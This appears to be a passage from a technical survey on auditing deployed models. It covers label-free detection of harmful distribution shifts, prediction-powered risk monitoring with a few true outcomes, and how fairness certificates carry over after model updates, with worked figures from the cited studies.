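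The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged, averaged over time, does not rise above its level before launch. The auditor cannot check this assumption without outcomes. Amoukou and colleagues say that realistic shifts violate it only slightly. Their experiments use a confidence sequence that Podkopaev and Ramdas apply only when the mean is constant, although the null hypothesis allows the mean to drift.

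They tested the method on 7,273 artificial shifts in four data sets, two of them regression problems (Californian house prices and demand for rental bikes). They compared each detector with a version of it that had access to the true errors. The method found 83% of the shifts that its counterpart found, and 11% of its alarms were false. Plugging the predicted errors into the tracker of Podkopaev and Ramdas found 67% of the shifts that its counterpart found, and 41% of the alarms were false. The percentages refer to different sets of shifts, because the method's counterpart flagged 2,971 shifts and the tracker's flagged 1,218. On census data from other states and years, with a classifier that predicts income, the method found 48% of harmful shifts and plugging in the predicted errors found 1%.

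For a fairness audit, the assumption would have to hold within each group. Also, no method that uses only features can detect a change in outcomes that leaves the features unchanged. For example, if a new drug raises one group's costs but everyone's recorded features stay the same, the second model's predictions will too.

A small number of true outcomes solves this problem. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. A second model supplies artificial labels for all 16. The monitor averages the loss over the 15 unlabelled cases, then corrects this average by the difference between the true and the artificial loss on the labelled case. The estimate is right on average however bad the artificial labels are, provided the auditor sets their weight using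 only earlier data. The false-alarm guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the second model.

The savings in the experiments were modest:

| Task | Risk passes the limit at step | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with added artificial labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model answering questions | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The delay fell by 20% for images and 12% for the language model. Part of the delay comes from the running average, which Zhang and colleagues keep in order to detect lasting deterioration. They also allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay every alarm. Better artificial labels brought the alarm for the language model forward, from step 509 with the weakest labelling model to step 450 with the strongest.

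These experiments again concern classifiers, but the correction works for any bounded loss. For health costs, the second model could predict the full year's cost from the first three months of bills. The best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by 60% if the true and artificial values of $G_t$ have a correlation of 0.8, and by 23% if the correlation is 0.5. The number of pairs needed falls by a smaller percentage, because the corrected estimate has a wider range than the original loss and the confidence sequence has to allow for it.

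### What a certificate is worth after an update

Owners also change their models on purpose. Ajarra and Basu (2026) point out in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that a full audit can take months, so the owner may update the model before it ends. Earlier methods required the owner to keep the model's answers on the audited cases unchanged. Ajarra and Basu object that this rules out nearly every useful update, because those answers largely determine the model.

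In one approach, the model's owner announces a class of models from which the next one will come. The auditor has the current model's answers on a random sample and looks for models in the class with the same gap in positive decisions between groups. A class is *weakly auditable* if the auditor can reliably find one such model, and *strongly auditable* if the auditor can find all of them. Every finite class is auditable in both senses, but classes with infinite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility, are not strongly auditable.

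A tolerance requires a new model's gap to be within the limit, even if it differs from the old model's gap. A model with no gap could therefore replace one with a gap of 0.04 and still comply. An owner who can name ten possible successors could have the auditor test all ten in advance on the same people. Each successor would then need evidence of 200 instead of 20, as with separate certificates for ten groups. For a successor with a gap of 0.02 and a limit in one direction, this takes about 1,060 pairs instead of 600.

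When the update isn't known in advance, the old certificate may still cover it if the predictions change only slightly. Suppose the auditor has shown that the gap is below 0.044, as in the earlier example with 1,000 pairs. If the new model changes no prediction by more than 0.003, or $150 a year, the gap changes by at most 0.006 and stays below 0.05.

For a larger update, the auditor can run both models on the same people and estimate the change in the gap. If the changes in the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.03, a tenth of that of the paired differences themselves, the normal approximation gives a margin ten times narrower than for the gap itself. Adding an upper bound on this change to the old upper bound gives a bound for the new model, with an error probability of at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The method also works for the gap in signed error,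 because the true costs cancel when the auditor subtracts one model's error from the other's, so the auditor does not have to wait a year for new costs. The old bound must still hold for today's population.
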